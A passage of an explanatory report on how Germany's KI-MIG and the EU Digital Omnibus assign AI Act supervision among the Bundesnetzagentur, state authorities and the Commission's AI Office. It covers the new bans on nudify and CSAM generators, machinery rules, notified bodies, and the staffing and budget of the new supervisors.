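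The two new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 are harder to enforce. The first covers AI that produces realistic images, video or sound showing an identifiable person's intimate body parts or sexual acts without that person's explicit consent. EU lawmakers mainly had in mind "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos into nude ones. The second covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

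A provider breaks these bans if its system's purpose is to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the system and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The EU's examples of precautions include removing such content from the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A business that uses an AI system breaks the bans only if it uses the system to make this material.

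An app that advertises nude pictures of classmates is an easy case. A general image generator with weak filters is much harder, because the authority has to find out what the generator produces and whether better filters would have been reasonable. The obvious method is to test the generator, but a tester who gets it to produce child sexual abuse material might commit a crime. The ban allows such tests where national law justifies them, so the authority would need to be sure that German criminal law does so before it began.

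The Digital Omnibus also lowered some maximum fines for small mid-caps, the EU's term for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. For most violations, they now pay at most the lower of the two amounts. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaches its transparency duties faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. The maximum for banned practices remains €35 million.

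Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article from a data protection consultancy, argues that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI. The consultancy has an obvious interest in this view, but it is probably right, at least until December 2027. An employer that screens CVs with AI already has to follow the GDPR, and a data protection authority can fine it for breaches, while the Bundesnetzagentur cannot yet apply the high-risk rules to the same software.

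The two fields also now overlap more. To find out whether software disadvantages applicants of a certain ethnic origin, a company may need data about their origin, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. They may use the data only if no other data, including artificial data, would work, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. In June the Greens wanted the Bundestag to clarify that data protection authorities supervise compliance with the old rule. The KI-MIG does not settle this for either rule, although more companies can rely on the new one.

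### Cases that moved to Brussels

The Digital Omnibus moved supervision of some AI systems from the national authorities to the Commission. The Commission's AI Office, which already supervised general-purpose AI models, is now also exclusively responsible for AI systems built on such a model if the same company or corporate group developed both. The Commission is also responsible for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

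If the developer of a language model sells its own chatbot, the AI Office checks whether the chatbot meets the Act. In some cases, especially in fields with specialised supervision, the national authority remains responsible instead. A German start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model answers to the Bundesnetzagentur.

The Commission supervises the provider and users within the same group of companies. An employer outside that group that uses the provider's chatbot to choose staff still has a German supervisor. Two authorities could therefore examine the same chatbot, the Commission as the provider's supervisor and the German authority as the employer's.

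The Bundesnetzagentur would normally enforce the new bans against a small company that builds a nudify app on somebody else's model. If the same problem appeared in an image generator that a large AI developer or platform runs itself, the AI Office in Brussels would handle the case. German authorities could ask the AI Office to act through the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's contact point. The AI Office should reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act.

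Four months is a long time if harmful pictures are spreading, but there are good reasons for the change. The best-known chatbots are the same in every member state, and without the change 27 countries would each have to examine them. The AI Office can also put more pressure on a large company than a German authority can. It can impose the fines in Article 99 and, if a company refuses to cooperate, further payments of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

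The change also leaves § 2 of the KI-MIG incomplete, because it makes the Bundesnetzagentur the default authority and does not mention the AI Office's new cases. EU law takes precedence, so the AI Office supervises those cases, but a company that reads only the German law could contact the wrong supervisor.

### Machinery and radio equipment

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028.

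For example, a factory robot might use AI to stop its arm when a worker comes too close. Before the change, § 2(2) of the KI-MIG would have made the state authority that inspects machines also responsible for this system under the AI Act. That authority will still inspect the robot, but it will apply machinery law instead of the AI Act. The manufacturer has one set of rules to follow, which was the purpose of the change.

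The AI Act's fines do not apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, so a manufacturer with a faulty safety system faces national penalties for breaking machinery law instead of an AI Act fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. The authority can still keep an unsafe machine off the market, which is often a bigger threat to a manufacturer than a fine.

The move may also have given the Bundesnetzagentur a small, unintended task. Only high-risk AI in machines leaves the AI Act's normal system, so the transparency duties still apply to, for example, a chatbot that answers questions from a machine tool's operators. § 2(2) covers only products in Section A, so on a literal reading the default rule now makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for the chatbot, while the state authority inspects everything else about the machine. The manufacturer would then have a second supervisor, which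 the federal government wanted to avoid.

The Bundestag had anticipated part of the change. It let the machinery authorities keep getting help from the coordination centre and ensured that the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health would continue to support them. The Bundestag's digital committee expected the authorities to need this help once machinery law contains detailed requirements for AI.

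Testing is less well prepared. Companies can test high-risk AI in machines under real conditions only if their member state allows it and sets up a framework, which it must first report to the Commission. § 14 of the KI-MIG, under which a test counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, covers only Section A products and Annex III systems, so a robot manufacturer cannot rely on it.

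Radio equipment, the product field that the Bundesnetzagentur supervises itself, remains in Section A, but fewer radio products will count as high-risk. Under the amended Article 6, if a product needs an outside assessment only because it might interfere with other radio signals, that assessment no longer makes its AI high-risk. EU lawmakers also clarified that AI used only for convenience or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Both changes reduce the work of federal and state product authorities.

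### Putting the German authorities in place

The KI-MIG created some parts of the new supervision on the day it took effect. Other parts depend on decisions by the Länder, the Bundesnetzagentur or the testing organisations.

| Part of the system | Position in July 2026 | Next fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative agreement with the Länder | Planned, not yet concluded | None in the KI-MIG |
| Authorities for state bodies | For each state to name | None in the KI-MIG |
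| AI market surveillance chamber | Legal basis since 29 July | First annual report by 31 March 2027 |
| Central complaints office | Bundesnetzagentur responsible since 29 July | None in the KI-MIG |
| Federal and state committee on AI | For the coordination centre to set up | None in the KI-MIG |
| Regulatory sandbox | Planned | In operation by 2 August 2027 |
| Notified bodies | Interim rule since 27 July | Applications by 28 January 2028 |

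The administrative agreement is the most important open item because it will determine whether a supplier of school software has one supervisor or up to 16. The bundling was still only a plan when the TÜV-Verband welcomed it on 10 July. The agreement has no legal deadline, and the postponement of the high-risk duties removed much of the pressure to conclude it quickly.

The states still face some pressure to name authorities, because the bans already apply to state bodies. If a state university used AI to monitor students' emotions during online exams, a student could complain to the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency would have to forward the complaint to the authority responsible under that state's law, and could not take the case itself under § 2(6). If the state had not named an authority, the complaint might not be handled.

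A state that waits for the agreement therefore takes a risk. It could instead name an existing office, such as its data protection authority, and transfer the work later. This would be sensible because few cases are likely before December 2027, and one or two experienced officials could probably handle them.

The chamber does not need such a decision, because its members already hold their posts at the Bundesnetzagentur. But it may have very little to do at first. It supervises only high-risk systems, and the AI Act's rules on which systems are high-risk do not apply to Annex III until 2 December 2027. On a strict reading, it has no systems to supervise before then.

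The rules on testing high-risk systems in real conditions do not depend on the postponed date, so a company that wants to try out new software with the Federal Police might already need the chamber's approval. The postponement gives the Bundestag a second chance to add the missing budget and qualification rules before the chamber takes decisions that someone could challenge in court.

The federal and state committee cannot be complete until each state has named its own authority or transferred the task. It could still begin with the Bundesnetzagentur, BaFin and the product authorities, which already share questions about where their responsibilities end.

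The Digital Omnibus indirectly added some work for the complaints office. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination bodies, can ask for documents that companies must keep under the AI Act. They now send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if it does not have them. If such a body wanted to examine a private bank's scoring system, BaFin would have to get the documents. This should help small bodies with little technical knowledge, but it is another task for authorities that are only starting to hire.

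The Bundesnetzagentur has until August 2027 to set up its AI sandbox. The Commission will write common rules on how sandboxes work, so an agency that starts before these are ready may have to change its procedures. The Digital Omnibus made sandboxes simpler to use. A company that wants to test its system in real conditions as part of a sandbox project can include the test in its sandbox plan instead of writing a separate test plan.

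### Who may test AI products

The Digital Omnibus also partly met the TÜV-Verband's call for fast authorisation. Testing organisations that are already authorised to assess products such as medical devices or lifts may also assess the high-risk AI in them without first obtaining a separate authorisation under the AI Act. The authority already responsible for them must have checked that they meet certain conditions, including independence and sufficient technical knowledge.

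According to the recitals, this permission lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. The organisations must apply for full authorisation by 28 January 2028. The high-risk duties for their products start on 2 August 2028, so the interim permission will expire before most manufacturers need an assessment. It helps companies that want to prepare early, but fully authorised organisations will still be needed.

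If an organisation applies on the last possible day, its authority has about six months to decide before the duties begin, which is tight, especially if many apply at once. A single application can cover both the AI Act and the relevant product law if that law provides for such a procedure. An organisation authorised under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. These rules should save the German authorities some repeated checks.

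The interim rule does not help with biometric systems such as face recognition, because no existing product law covers them. Organisations that want to test these systems must go through the full procedure with the BSI, or with the cybersecurity authority that will replace it in this role. The duties for biometric systems also start earlier, on 2 December 2027. If Germany is short of testing organisations, the shortage will probably appear first in biometric systems.

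An applicant must also state which kinds of AI it can assess, using a new EU list of codes. The list has separate codes for, for example, systems that work with images, systems that work with text, and new technologies, including AI agents. An organisation that can test image recognition in scanners will not automatically be allowed to test a medical chatbot.

### Posts and money

In the Bundestag's digital committee, the AfD had criticised a cost of €49 million a year and 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur. Both numbers match the government's bill, but the €49 million is the estimated yearly cost for all federal, state and municipal authorities, and the Bundesnetzagentur accounts for only about a quarter of it.

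The AfD's number of posts also leaves out other federal authorities. The Bundesregierung calculated the following needs:

| Federal authority | New posts | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 43 | €12.5 million |
| BSI | 13 | €2.5 million |
| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 | €1.5 million |
| Federal data protection commissioner | Not stated | €1.0 million |
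| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | €1.0 million, from 2027 |

These costs total more than the €15.9 million that the government stated as the federal share of the €49 million. The difference probably comes mainly from overheads, which the table includes.

About 33 of the 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur are for the AI work itself, and the rest are for general administration. These staff would have to inspect companies, advise other authorities, handle complaints, run the sandbox and prepare the chamber's decisions. There may be enough of them while the agency mainly checks bans and transparency notices. The number looks very small for the work after December 2027, when the agency also becomes responsible for AI in recruitment, worker management and critical infrastructure across the country.

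The 43 posts were an estimate of the agency's needs, and the KI-MIG did not create them. Posts and money come from the federal budget, and the government left the details to the budget negotiations of the following years. It expected the ministries to cover the extra costs within their own sections of the budget. A ministry that has to save money could therefore give AI supervision fewer posts than the bill assumed.

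The digital ministry is to fund the Bundesnetzagentur's AI work from its budget, but the posts are to come from the responsible ministry's budget. The agency belongs to the economics ministry, so two ministries may have to agree before it can hire anyone.

The postponed timetable makes a slow start less damaging. The agency has 16 months between the start of the KI-MIG and the first high-risk duties. AI specialists who arrive during 2027 would still have time to learn the work. If the posts came only with the 2028 budget, the agency would have to recruit its inspectors after those duties had begun to apply to companies.
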